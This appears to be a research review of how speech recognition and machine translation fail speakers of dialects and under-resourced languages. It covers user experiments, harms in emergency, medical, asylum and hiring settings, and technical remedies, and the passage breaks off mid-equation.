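Researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who used voice technology at least several times a week. On a video call, each person made 14 requests, such as for the weather or a song, to what they thought was a new voice assistant. The researchers were actually playing prepared replies in a synthetic voice. Half the participants, chosen at random, got five wrong replies, such as a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30, and the other half got one.

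Black participants who got five wrong replies were more self-conscious afterwards than those who got one. They also reported less positive emotion, lower self-esteem and a lower opinion of the social groups they belonged to. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 for those who got one wrong reply. White participants rated it 5.06 after five wrong replies and 4.77 after one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The extra errors also lowered white participants' self-esteem, though less than Black participants', and had little effect on most of the other measures.

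Wenzel and colleagues explain the difference with research on microaggressions, which are small everyday slights. If people have often treated someone's way of speaking as a sign of low intelligence, a machine's "I didn't understand" may remind them of that treatment. The experiment is good evidence that the same errors can affect Black users more, but it did not test this explanation directly. The researchers also predicted an increase in negative emotions such as anxiety, but they do not list such an increase in their summary of the results.

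The error rate in the experiment may not match that of current products. Wenzel and colleagues based it on Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 word error rate for Black speakers, which counts wrong words rather than failed requests. An assistant can often carry out a command despite a wrong word. Recognisers have also improved since 2020, so people who use the best current tools probably meet fewer errors than the participants who got five wrong replies out of 14.

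The experiment measured feelings right after a single session, so it can't show what happens after years of occasional errors. It also compared people by race, not dialect, so it doesn't show whether Black users who speak AAE react differently from those who don't.

### How many people give up?

In Liang and Wassink's survey, 49.8% chose "I just stop using it" from a list of ways to deal with a problem. The figure was 80% (20 people) in Tucson and 36.1% on the Gulf Coast. Liang and Wassink describe these people as having completely discontinued speech recognition. But many of them probably meant that they gave up on a particular request or device, since the question was about handling problems and all the participants had said that they regularly used voice technology. The questionnaire also asked which devices people had stopped using and why, which would be a better measure, but Liang and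 Wassink do not analyse those answers.

Some users give up. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant with an African accent who abandoned a voice assistant after repeated failures. Another participant could set a timer only by switching from an Indian accent to an American one, and wondered whether an app would be quicker. One of Wenzel and Kaufman's interviewees missed important meetings because his assistant had entered them wrongly in his calendar. His colleagues blamed him, and he went back to a paper diary.

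Giving up on a voice tool when it fails is not always possible or safe. A woman in the same study described driving without knowing where she was going because her phone could not recognize her speech, and she called this dangerous.

People who give up on voice assistants may not come back. Liang and Wassink cite work by Pospisil, Sauter and colleagues (2022) in which about 76% of those who found the effort and worries excessive said they would never return. That research covered users and non-users in general, so it does not show whether dialect speakers leave more often. To find out, researchers would need to follow speakers of different varieties for months and record the error rates they encounter and how much they use the tools.

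### High expectations and willingness to help

Despite their complaints, 81% of Liang and Wassink's participants said they expected voice tools to understand them at least 75% of the time. The paper contrasts these expectations with how badly the tools perform for these communities, but it did not measure that performance. The question is also ambiguous, because "How often do you expect" can mean what people think should happen or what they think will happen. If participants took it in the second sense, most were saying that the tools usually work for them.

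Of the participants, 75.5% would give voice samples to help improve recognition of different dialects, 17.9% might and 6.6% would not. People who volunteer for a study of speech technology are probably more willing to do this than people who don't. Some also wanted something in return. One Atlanta participant, who had felt embarrassed and defeated by the errors, offered to help so that devices would work for similar speakers, but expected payment.

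### Few studies outside the United States

Nearly all of this research is about people living in the United States, and very little of it covers how speakers of regional dialects elsewhere react to voice tools. Wenzel and Kaufman heard from two participants whose families had trouble using Hindi and Korean assistants because of their regional accents. These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest the problem is not specific to English.

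An experiment by researchers in Ireland and Wales did include a comparison group but studied second-language speakers. *Mental Workload and Language Production in Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction* (Wu, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 native English speakers with 16 native Mandarin speakers who rated their English as moderate. Each person used Google Assistant in English for 12 tasks, such as setting an alarm. The researchers showed the tasks as pictures so that participants had to find their own words.

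Afterwards, participants rated how demanding and frustrating the tasks had been. On a scale from 0 to 120, the average workload was 27 for the native speakers and 42 for the Mandarin speakers. But the native speakers used an average of 2.3 commands per task and the Mandarin speakers 2.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting repeated commands would therefore not have revealed the Mandarin speakers' extra effort. The native speakers' average also suggests that people often repeat commands even in their first language, which is another reason not to attribute all the repetition in Liang and Wassink's survey to dialect.

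The extra workload in this experiment probably came more from finding the right English words than from recognition errors, since the Mandarin speakers did not need more commands. But Wu and colleagues left failed tasks out of that count, so the count would not show whether one group gave up more often. Speakers of under-resourced languages also have to use an assistant in another language if it does not support their first, and that can take more effort even when the assistant recognizes every word.

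## What happens when a public service or employer relies on these tools?

Patients, asylum seekers and job applicants often can't spot a tool's mistakes and try again, because a hospital, government or employer chose the tool and may be the only one to see its output. Someone whose own phone misrecognizes their speech can usually see the mistake and repeat what they said.

Evidence about the consequences varies in strength. A recorded harm is a case in which someone lost something, such as an asylum claim, and people who examined the case blamed the tool. A measured error is found in a test and may or may not hurt anyone in practice. An inferred risk is a harm that researchers expect from known errors but have not observed. Recorded harms are the hardest to find, partly because people who never see the output, or can't read it, can't report its mistakes.

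### One wrong street name

A recogniser can have a low average error rate and still get the most important word wrong. Suppose a caller says, "Please send an ambulance to Alemany Boulevard because my father has fallen down the stairs and he cannot breathe properly." If the recogniser gets only "Alemany" wrong, the word error rate (WER) is 5%, but the ambulance has no usable address.

Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues tested 15 recognisers from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on street names spoken by people in the United States, and found an average error rate of 44% (*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, 2026). Together AI, a company involved in the research, gives a figure of 39% in *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), published 11 days later, and does not explain the difference. According to the post, 78 people made 2,262 recordings of the names of San Francisco boulevards.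 The table compares speakers by their primary language.

| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Street names transcribed correctly | 64% | 46% |
| Average distance from the intended destination after an error | 1.26 miles | 2.40 miles |

One large version of Whisper had a WER of 14% on general speech but got 27% of the street names wrong. Street names are hard for a decoder that relies on familiar word sequences, because almost any name can follow a phrase like "take me to". *AfriVox-v2* also found that the most accurate recogniser it tested made more errors in sentences with names and numbers.

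Names are also too rare to have much effect on the average. Leaving aside inserted words, the average is:

$$\mathrm{WER} = q\,e_{\text{names}} + (1-q)\,e_{\text{other}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of words that are names, and the two $e$ terms are the error rates for names and for all other words. If 2% of words are names, and a recogniser gets 40% of names and 4% of other words wrong, its WER is 4.7%. Halving the errors on names would lower the WER only to 4.3%, so a developer who judged the system by its WER would see little reason to fix them.

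Together AI estimates that these errors could cost San Francisco's taxi passengers about $4 each time. Over a year, that would total $2.1 million and 43,500 hours of delays, which implies about 525,000 errors that each cause a five-minute delay. The error rates were measured, but the cost and delays are inferred. A driver or passenger would often notice the wrong street before setting off.

### Emergency texts in 55 languages

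A 911 centre in an Ohio city of 900,000 people accepts text messages in 55 languages. Software from an outside company, which says it uses Microsoft Azure, detects the language and translates the message for the dispatcher. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe a visit to the centre in September 2025 with two colleagues, who tried texting in Arabic and Nepali and both ran into problems.

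The software was designed only for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Messages in non-Latin scripts get through only on AT&T's network.

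This was an informal trial by two people, so it gives no error rate, and the centre had none either. Its supplier had provided no evaluation data, and nobody was checking whether the service achieved its aim of faster responses. Mistakes can easily go unnoticed because the dispatcher usually can't read the original message, and the texter sees neither the English translation nor any notice that a machine is translating. Court and colleagues do not describe an emergency that went wrong because of the tool, so the risk of harm to callers is inferred.

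They want the service to tell texters about the machine translation so they can choose simpler wording. They acknowledge that a long warning could waste time in an emergency, and say researchers should test this.

People who can speak safely are better off calling, because the city provides human interpreters for calls. Dispatchers ask texters whether they can call instead. In 2024, interpreters helped with about 4,000 of 670,000 calls (0.6%), although 6.4% of residents over the age of five speak English less than very well. Some of these residents may avoid calling or ask an English-speaking relative to call for them. A local news report said people could now text "instead of relying on language interpreters", which could discourage them from calling, the option dispatchers prefer. Someone hiding from an attacker may only be able to text, and has to depend on machine translation.

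### Medical notes and health advice

Some doctors use software that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. In Australian hospitals and general practices, these tools have made mistakes, left things out and invented text, according to the University of Western Australia's *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias*. The article adds that speech recognisers may miss common words from other languages, such as "Boorloo", an Indigenous name for Perth.

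A doctor can correct the notes but can easily miss a plausible mistake on a busy day, and a patient who never sees the notes can't object. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some hospitals have people check the transcripts. It also quotes Sarah Myers West, of the research group AI Now Institute, who warns that misheard accents could lead to a wrong diagnosis, but it gives no example of this happening. A hospital would have to compare the notes with recordings of people who speak different varieties to find out whether the notes are worse for some patients.

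People who can't see a doctor may ask a chatbot instead. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a test of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small, on questions that refugees might ask. Eight linguists compared answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish with answers in English, making 655 evaluations in total. Every model's answers were less accurate and less useful in these languages than in English, and the accuracy gap was largest for Kurdish and Pashto.

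In one question, a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss said they could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. The models listed herbal remedies in every non-English run, but in English Gemini sometimes refused and urged the person to get medical care. Safety training can work less well in languages with little training data.

Other answers were risky because they ignored the person's situation. One answer in Farsi told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. Fluent wording would not have made this advice any safer, so better language skills alone would not fix the problem.

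No patient acted on these answers, and newer models may do better. Respond Crisis Translation supplies human translators, so it has an interest in showing what machines get wrong, but it has published the data so others can check it.

### Asylum claims and courts

The clearest recorded harms come from asylum cases in the United States. Officials compare applicants' written statements with their interview answers, and a mismatch can make a true account look false. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto speaker whose claim a US court denied because her application did not match her interviews. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who worked with her, saw the case as an example of the damage a bad translation can do. A newsletter item, *Faulty translations jeopardize asylum applications*, reports that mismatches can arise because models sometimes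 turn "I" into "we" in English, so officials may think several people filed a single application.

Another woman told US authorities in Spanish that "mi jefe" had abused her, using a colloquial term for "my father". According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*, a tool translated the phrase literally as "my boss", and the authorities at first denied her asylum. Spanish has plenty of training data, so a general shortage of text probably doesn't explain the error. The tool failed on informal usage, much as the 911 software struggled with everyday Arabic.

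These few cases have received a lot of coverage. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* retells the Pashto case, and Futurism's *Language Barrier* retells the Spanish one. Both accounts come from people at Respond Crisis Translation, which says that machine translation often leads to denials but gives no count. It also says that its human translators have helped people win after a first denial, which suggests that a human can sometimes repair the damage for applicants who find one.

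The US Department of Homeland Security has promised human translators for asylum seekers with limited English. *Faulty translations jeopardize asylum applications* reports that the department does not always provide them, and that some immigration officials use Google Translate. According to Futurism, the border agency's app covers only a handful of languages. When someone tried to translate a page of common questions into Haitian Creole, the app produced a string of letters. A reader would notice that failure, but not a fluent mistranslation such as "my boss".

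European Union law gives asylum seekers a right to human translation in personal interviews, but not at every stage of the asylum process. Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025) reports that Austrian authorities use the program DeepL to translate information about applicants' home countries. Aid organisations told the researchers that Austrian border guards also use automatic translation to talk to people on the move. If a guard and the person they are talking to share no language, a mistranslation may go unnoticed.

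Mistakes can also enter a case after translation. The UK Home Office has a tool that summarises asylum cases for the officials who decide them. The Home Office's own evaluation found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or had information missing (Johari, 2026). These errors could add to a gap between languages, though the 9% figure is not evidence of one. If translation had introduced a mistake into 10% of files, and summarising errors were independent of those mistakes, about 18% of files would contain at least one error. Johari adds that the summaries don't show officials where they differ from what the applicant said.

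Human interpreters make mistakes too. Public Law Project's *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice* examined 271 decisions by a UK immigration tribunal and found that misunderstandings and translation errors can affect whether judges believe an applicant. According to EIN's coverage of the report, interpreters said that judges often ask them to give applicants only the gist of what people have said. A fair test of machine translation would compare it with interpreters working under these conditions. Interpreters do have the advantage of being able to stop and ask what a speaker means by a word like "jefe".

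Some US courtrooms also use speech recognition to transcribe hearings, according to Axios. West warns that errors could put false information into criminal cases, though this risk is also inferred. It should be smaller if the court keeps the recording and a lawyer who knows the speaker's dialect checks the disputed passages.

### Automated job interviews

In an automated interview, the applicant records answers to set questions. A speech recogniser transcribes them, and a second program predicts from the text how a human rater would score each answer. HireVue, a US company, sells one of the best-known systems. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) reports HireVue's own figures for its transcripts. The average word error rate is below 10% for English speakers in the United States and between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers, depending on their country, with the highest rate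 for speakers from China. HireVue puts the error rate of human transcription at 5–10% but says it would be too slow and expensive to have people transcribe millions of answers.

Higher transcription error rates for a group do not necessarily lower its interview scores. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (2025), Hickman, Langer and colleagues tested this on two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed each interview with one human method and four automatic ones, then trained scoring models on the different transcripts. The commercial recognisers' accuracy differed between groups in nearly every comparison, including white interviewees versus people of colour and native versus second-language speakers. But the transcription errors had no meaningful effect on how well the models' scores matched the original ratings for each group, or on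 the gaps between the groups' average scores.

This is the best evidence against assuming that a gap in speech recognition accuracy leads to a gap in hiring. A model that scores a whole answer may not need every word. Individuals could still be harmed, because average scores can look fair even if a few people with very bad transcripts get the wrong score. And if the original raters marked people down for their accents, a model could reproduce that prejudice and still match their ratings.

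Language models add a different problem because their scores may reflect wording as well as content. *Invisible Filters* (2025) found that language models scored interview transcripts from the UK higher than those from India on every measure. Both groups were looking for jobs, but their answers may have differed in quality, and no hiring professionals scored the same transcripts for comparison. Most of the transcription errors the researchers found involved names, so misheard words probably explain little of the difference in scores.

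*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested models with markers of accent and with cautious phrases such as "I think". All the models penalised the cautious phrases, but about half showed no significant bias against the accent markers. The paper reports that larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest accent bias, citing a very small p-value. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, but the difference in scores can still be tiny. Like the earlier tests of covert prejudice, these tests did not measure what happened to real applicants.

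A human recruiter may not correct for a bad transcript either. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 people one-minute clips of talks by South Asian men. Software gave each speaker either an American or an Indian accent. Each viewer saw one clip with accurate subtitles and another with faulty ones from Google Meet, the least accurate of seven services. Viewers rated the speakers from 1 to 5.

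| Accent | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| American | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |

In an experiment by Kadoma and colleagues, viewers rated speakers about half a point lower when the subtitles contained software errors. The speaker's accent made no significant difference, but both accents were shown with the same faulty subtitles. Outside the experiment, a speaker whose accent causes more errors would be marked down more often. The experiment did not involve hiring, so the risk that faulty captions on a recorded interview would affect a recruiter's judgment is an inference.

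Few people in the process can spot the problem. Applicants may never see their transcript, and employers mostly rely on the vendor. Two of the Australian recruiters Sheard interviewed had asked their vendors whether the system put people with accents at a disadvantage. The vendors reassured them but offered no evidence. Only 6% of the applicants in HireVue's training ratings came from Australia and New Zealand, compared with 78% from North America.

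### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, Public Justice and other civil rights groups filed a complaint against HireVue and Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. They filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Public Justice, 2025). The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns an Intuit employee identified only as D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. D.K. had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons and earned a bonus each year. In 2024, Intuit asked her to do a HireVue interview for a manager's job.

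D.K. asked for a human captioner so she could follow the questions. Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles, but according to the complaint there was no such option. She had to use Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback to "practice active listening".

All of this is D.K.'s side of the case. She describes the poor captions from her own experience, but she only infers that software misheard her answers and lowered her score. Her complaint cites studies in which recognisers did badly on deaf and Indigenous speakers, and includes neither her transcript nor her score. It says HireVue's platform can score answers automatically but doesn't show that the platform scored hers. HireVue's chief science officer told Axios that its assessments consider only job-related skills and not race or background.

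The complaint gives a stronger example from D.K.'s earlier work on Intuit's phone lines. Software measured how closely employees followed their scripts, and it gave D.K. a low score because it misheard her. She and her manager worked out the cause, but no one corrected the score, and her supervisors told her that nothing could make the measurement more accurate. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her highly. Dialect speakers could run into the same problem with this software, although a deaf accent is not a dialect.

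### Moderating posts

Social networks use classifiers to find posts that may break their rules. Depending on the network, the classifier may remove these posts or send them to a human moderator. A classifier trained mostly on standard English can flag harmless posts written in dialect or miss abuse in languages that were scarce in its training data.

Tests on related tasks suggest both failures are plausible. The blocked-word filter for the C4 training collection removed documents classed as African American English (AAE) far more often than other documents, and models sometimes labelled a post's sentiment differently when it was written in AAE rather than standard English. But a network's own moderation system may work differently, so the risk to real users is inferred from these tests.

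Respond Crisis Translation's test gives some evidence from Asian languages. It used Gemini to judge the same answers that the linguists had evaluated. The linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, and Gemini flagged them in 159. Gemini never expressed uncertainty, and it sometimes credited an answer with a safety warning it did not contain. A moderation system with similar faults would leave its operator too confident that it was working.

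Someone whose post disappears is likely to notice, and can appeal if the network allows it. But an appeal does little good if the reviewer can't read the language or relies on the same translation tool. People who report abuse may never learn that a classifier misread the post they reported.

### Voice advice for farmers and pupils

A farmer who can't read could ask a voice assistant how to treat a plant disease. In parts of Mozambique, 81% of women are not literate and only 20% understand Portuguese, according to ICTworks' *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), a guest post by the language charity CLEAR Global. Most of these women couldn't use written advice in Portuguese.

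CLEAR Global lists several reasons why voice tools fail the people who need them most. Portuguese models usually follow European or Brazilian speech, and most can't handle people mixing languages. Many voice datasets consist mainly of recordings of young men from cities, so the tools may struggle to understand an older woman from a village. The post gives no error rates for these groups, but other research has measured errors in similar settings. In Ghana, for example, recognisers got more than half the words wrong in conversations about health.

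A voice assistant for farmers works only if every step does. If a recogniser understands 80% of questions and the language model gives good advice for 80% of those, only 64% of questions lead to good advice, even if the synthetic voice is perfect. A farmer may not discover a mistake until the crop fails, and may then blame the weather. A local farm adviser could catch the error earlier, but automatic services are often most in demand where there are too few advisers.

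The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* makes a strong case that farmers, pupils and health workers need information in their own languages. Neither it nor CLEAR Global gives trial results. Showing that the advice helps would require comparing farmers' harvests or pupils' learning with and without the tool, because people can like a service without benefiting from it.

Axios reports that teachers use speech recognition for oral reading tests, captions and language lessons. *Investigating accent bias in AI intelligibility of L2 English* (2026) found that the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with a learner's first language. Five human experts who transcribed 40 responses from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish did not show the same bias. A learner who practises with a phone could therefore conclude that their pronunciation is wrong when people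 would understand it. A teacher can correct that impression in class, but a pupil who studies alone may not know to question the phone's results.

### When an imperfect tool helps

D.K.'s work at Intuit also shows that an imperfect tool can be useful. Intuit had refused her request for human captioning on customer calls, so she used automatic captions. She worried about their accuracy, but customers rated her highly and she usually solved their problems. The captions helped her do the job, even though the script-checking software misjudged how well she did it. One difference is that when a caption made no sense, she could ask the customer to repeat themselves.

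Automatic translation can help in a similar way, and it is fast, cheap and available on a phone. The researchers who studied Austria's asylum system think it carries serious risks but accept that people often need it urgently when no interpreter is available. They recommend keeping it out of high-risk decisions. Using it to tell someone where to find a doctor or a bed is easier to justify, since the person can soon find out whether the directions were right.

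Automated interviews can also have benefits, though the evidence is not specific to speakers of a dialect or an under-resourced language. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, found that applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to get a job offer, and the people hired were no less productive. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). Applicants were randomly assigned to the AI, a human interviewer or a choice between them, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants with particular accents could still have done worse despite the average gain.

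Whether an imperfect tool is worth using depends on what it replaces. Court and colleagues object that supporters of machine translation often compare it with having no language help, although US law requires emergency services to provide language access. A tool that would improve a service with no interpreter can make a service worse if it replaces a qualified one.

### Do missing tools push people towards dominant languages?

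If a phone understands English but not Navajo, a Navajo speaker may use English with the phone, and perhaps eventually with their children. Liang and Wassink's survey provides good evidence for the first step, since many respondents changed how they spoke when using voice technology.

The idea that these habits spread to family life is still conjecture. Someone can use English with a phone all day and speak another language at dinner. Parents also have stronger reasons to choose a dominant language, such as schools, jobs and moving to a city. Even a strong correlation between missing tools and language decline would not show which caused which, since companies have less reason to build tools for a language people are already abandoning.

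Khanna and Li found many languages that are strong in daily life but nearly absent online, so a language can thrive without much digital support, at least for now. That could change as more schools, clinics and government offices rely on voice tools.

Switching also requires knowing the dominant language. A woman in Mozambique who doesn't understand Portuguese can't switch to it just because an app offers nothing else. For her, the more immediate result is going without the service or asking a relative to use it for her.

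## Which technical remedies narrow the gap, and how far?

Developers can adapt a recogniser to a new language or dialect with as little as ten transcribed sentences or as much as hundreds of hours of recordings. More recordings usually help, but not always enough. With about 200 hours of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, the best of three recognisers still had a word error rate (WER) of 56%. Some remedies also improve performance in one language but worsen it in others.

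### A few examples at the time of use

The version of Omnilingual ASR for new languages needs the least data because it works from a few transcribed recordings without further training. To test it, Keren and colleagues left 32 languages out of the training data and gave the model random examples from the same collection as each test recording.

| Model | Examples | CER on the 32 languages |
|---|---|---|
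| Simple decoder | None | 26.3% |
| Larger decoder | None | 31.0% |
| Larger decoder, trained to use examples | 5 | 17.6% |
| Larger decoder, trained to use examples | 10 | 14.4% |

Some of the gain comes from learning how a language spells its sounds. In German, one of the 32 languages, the larger decoder turned "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") into "vas komt als nekstes" without examples. With examples, its only mistake was to write "kommt" with a single "m".

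A character error rate (CER) of 14.4% is still high. If errors were independent, $1 - 0.856^5$, or 54%, of five-letter words would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer words would be wrong, but a person would still have to correct the transcript. The result may also be optimistic for a language with no close relatives, because half of the 32 languages were well-resourced.

Choosing examples close in meaning to the test recording helps a little. In a similar experiment by Keren and colleagues, it lowered the character error rate (CER) from 17.9% to 15.9% on one collection. However, the software that finds these examples must already support the language. The version that uses ten examples is also less accurate on some languages it was trained on. Its CER on the mostly religious readings was 4.3%, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary version.

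### Borrowing from related languages

Transfer from a language the model already knows can save many hours of recording. Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on languages of Vanuatu (*Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, 2026). After one hour of training speech, the word error rate was 33% for Bislama and 69% for Nafsan, and after ten hours it fell to 20% and 48%. Bislama takes much of its vocabulary from English, which probably explains most of the difference between the two languages.

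*Dialect Matters* (Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) compared two ways to train a speech recogniser for an Indian dialect without using any speech in that dialect. One used speech from the nearest large language, and the other used smaller amounts of speech from neighbouring dialects.

| Dialect tested | Training speech | Hours | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaipuri | Rajasthani and Marwari | 16.8 | 30.9% | 15.1% |
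| Jaipuri | Marwari only | 7.2 | 30.1% | 16.2% |
| Thethi | Seven related varieties | 50.6 | 41.2% | 13.2% |
| Thethi | Four dialects among those seven | 15.6 | 35.3% | 14.7% |
| Haryanvi | Hindi, Bundeli and Khariboli | 101.7 | 93.0% | 145.2% |
| Haryanvi | Bundeli and Khariboli | 1.7 | 51.3% | 26.7% |

The Haryanvi result may reflect a failure in training rather than a problem with using Hindi, because a CER of 145% means the recogniser was writing many characters that nobody had said. In the other two comparisons, leaving out the larger languages lowered WER but slightly raised CER, so a few hours of neighbouring dialects did about as well as two or three times as much speech that included larger languages. Across all the varieties they tested, though, Dhasmana and colleagues found that closer relatives helped more on average.

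Adding a related language also seems to matter less once a developer has recordings of the dialect itself. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) fine-tuned a recogniser on Garhwali, a language of the Indian Himalayas, with and without first training it on Hindi. Over five random seeds, the average WER was 47.2% with Hindi and 47.0% without. Adding Hindi lowered the WER for two seeds and raised it for three. The Hindi recordings came from FLEURS, which has only about 12 hours of speech per language, and a larger collection might have helped more.

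### Synthetic speech

Developers who cannot record more people can generate artificial sentences and have a synthetic voice read them. Ibaraki and Chiang (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Data Augmentation for Low-Resource ASR*, tried this on four languages with less than five hours of recordings each. One method replaced every word in a sentence with a random word from the training data. The resulting sentences were nonsense, but they gave the recogniser new combinations of sounds.

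The best method lowered the word error rate from 75.4% to 61.1% for Nashta, a Slavic variety of the Balkans with 48 minutes of recordings. For Kakabe, a language of Guinea, the rate fell only from 50.5% to 49.1%. Using more synthetic speech than real speech made the recogniser worse. The training and test recordings shared speakers, and Nashta had only four, so accuracy for new speakers could be lower.

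Synthetic speech can also replace some of the recordings in a larger collection. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) found that 250 real hours of Hausa plus 250 synthetic hours worked as well as 500 real hours. They put the cost of real recordings at $100 to $150 an hour or more, and of synthetic speech at less than 1% of that. The second 250 hours would cost at least $25,000 to record but only a few hundred dollars to generate, not counting the cost of building the voice.

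The gains were smaller in languages with less data. For Chichewa, WER fell by about 6.5% in relative terms, which would lower a WER of 40% to 37.4%. For Dholuo, it improved on some test recordings but not on others. The method also needs a language model that can write the language and a synthetic voice that can speak it, and the languages most in need of data often have neither. DeRenzi and colleagues trained their synthetic voices on Bible recordings by men, so all the synthetic speech was male. A recogniser trained on a lot of it could become worse at transcribing women's speech.

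Artificial text is no more reliable. Adjovi and colleagues found that artificial sentences did little good and some harm in Fongbe, and they also tested Hausa. About 490 Hausa sentences written by Gemini changed their program's accuracy at identifying parts of speech by 0.05 points. Gemini produced only two usable sentences for the test of finding names in Hausa, so that test shows almost nothing about whether the method works.

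### Fine-tuning on new recordings

The most dependable remedy is to record more people. *WAXAL*, which Google and five African partners released in February 2026, covers 27 African languages. For 19 of them, it includes about 2,340 hours of transcribed recordings for speech recognition, in which 5,021 people describe pictures in their own words. The team fine-tuned three recognisers on each of the 19 languages. The table gives the average word error rate (WER).

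| Recogniser | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 122.5% | 51.2% | 58% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 98.1% | 43.4% | 56% |
| MMS | 51.2% | 42.3% | 17% |

The relative reduction divides the improvement by the starting WER. For Whisper this is:

$$\frac{122.5 - 51.2}{122.5} \approx 58\%$$

In a 100-word message, Whisper's errors would fall from about 122 to 51. That is a large improvement, but about half the words would still be wrong, and most people would find it easier to type the message. The same 58% reduction would turn a WER of 12% into 5%, which is good enough for many uses. MMS had the smallest reduction, at 17%, but ended with the lowest WER because it started with a much lower one. The 17% figure compares 17 languages before fine-tuning with all 19 afterwards. For the same 17 languages, the reduction was about 22%.

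Results varied widely between languages. After fine-tuning, MMS had a WER of 19% for Luganda and 76% for Ikposo, even though Ikposo had more than twice as many hours of transcribed speech. MMS already supported Luganda but not Ikposo. *WAXAL* describes the gains as consistent across models and languages, but in its results, MMS's WER for Lingala rose from 29% to 33%.

Fine-tuning also failed to make Whisper accurate in two languages. In Amharic, its WER after training was still 93%. Whisper no longer used the wrong script, but its tokeniser splits each Amharic character into several bytes, and the model often failed to reassemble them. More than half its transcripts contained the symbol that computers display for an unreadable character. In Malagasy, Whisper's WER was 106%, and about 87% of its transcripts got stuck repeating the same text. Gemma had a WER of 23% after training on the same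 Malagasy recordings, so a team that tried only Whisper might wrongly conclude that it needed more data.

WER may make some of these systems look less useful than they are, since a farmer's question might still be understandable with several words misspelled. The team had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how much meaning the fine-tuned Gemma's transcripts preserved, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.74. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic rated 99 transcripts, and their scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.71. But even with an average of 0.74, some transcripts may have lost the meaning completely, which would matter a great deal in a clinic.

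### What a recogniser forgets

Fine-tuning a model on one language can make it worse at others, because it changes parameters the model also uses for those languages. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Xiao and colleagues measured it after training the small version of Whisper on Lelepa, another language of Vanuatu, for which they had less than four hours of recordings. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

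| | English WER | French WER | Chinese CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.7% | 24.3% | 34.6% |
| After LoRA | 18.9% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| After full fine-tuning | 26.2% | 40.3% | 45.0% |

LoRA harmed English recognition less than full fine-tuning did, though elsewhere the paper gives LoRA's English word error rate (WER) as 21.2%. Recognition of Lelepa improved only slightly in exchange for the loss in English. With two hours of training speech, its WER was 76% with LoRA and 84% with full fine-tuning.

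LoRA did not always protect earlier learning. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on Nafsan and then on Lelepa, its WER for Nafsan rose from 53% to 84% with LoRA. With full fine-tuning it stayed at about 46%, but the model learned Lelepa poorly. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found that LoRA had no significant advantage in translation models, and that forgetting was worst in small models trained on large datasets. A newer method, which varies how strongly the training examples change the model, may do better. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that it reduced forgetting by 93% on average in tests on language models, but it is unclear whether it would work as well for speech.

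A simpler solution is to keep the original model and switch to the fine-tuned one only for Lelepa. That works if the user can choose the language in advance, but not if they mix Lelepa and English in one sentence.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other styles of speech in the same language. Fine-tuning MMS on *WAXAL*'s picture descriptions raised its average word error rate on FLEURS readings from 36% to 42% in six of the same languages. Meta had trained MMS on FLEURS, and the new training replaced part of what it had learned there.

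### Training for accents and dialects

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the average error over all training recordings, so a model can improve its score by getting better at the most common accents. Fairness-based methods change the goal. One of them, group distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the worst group's error as small as possible:

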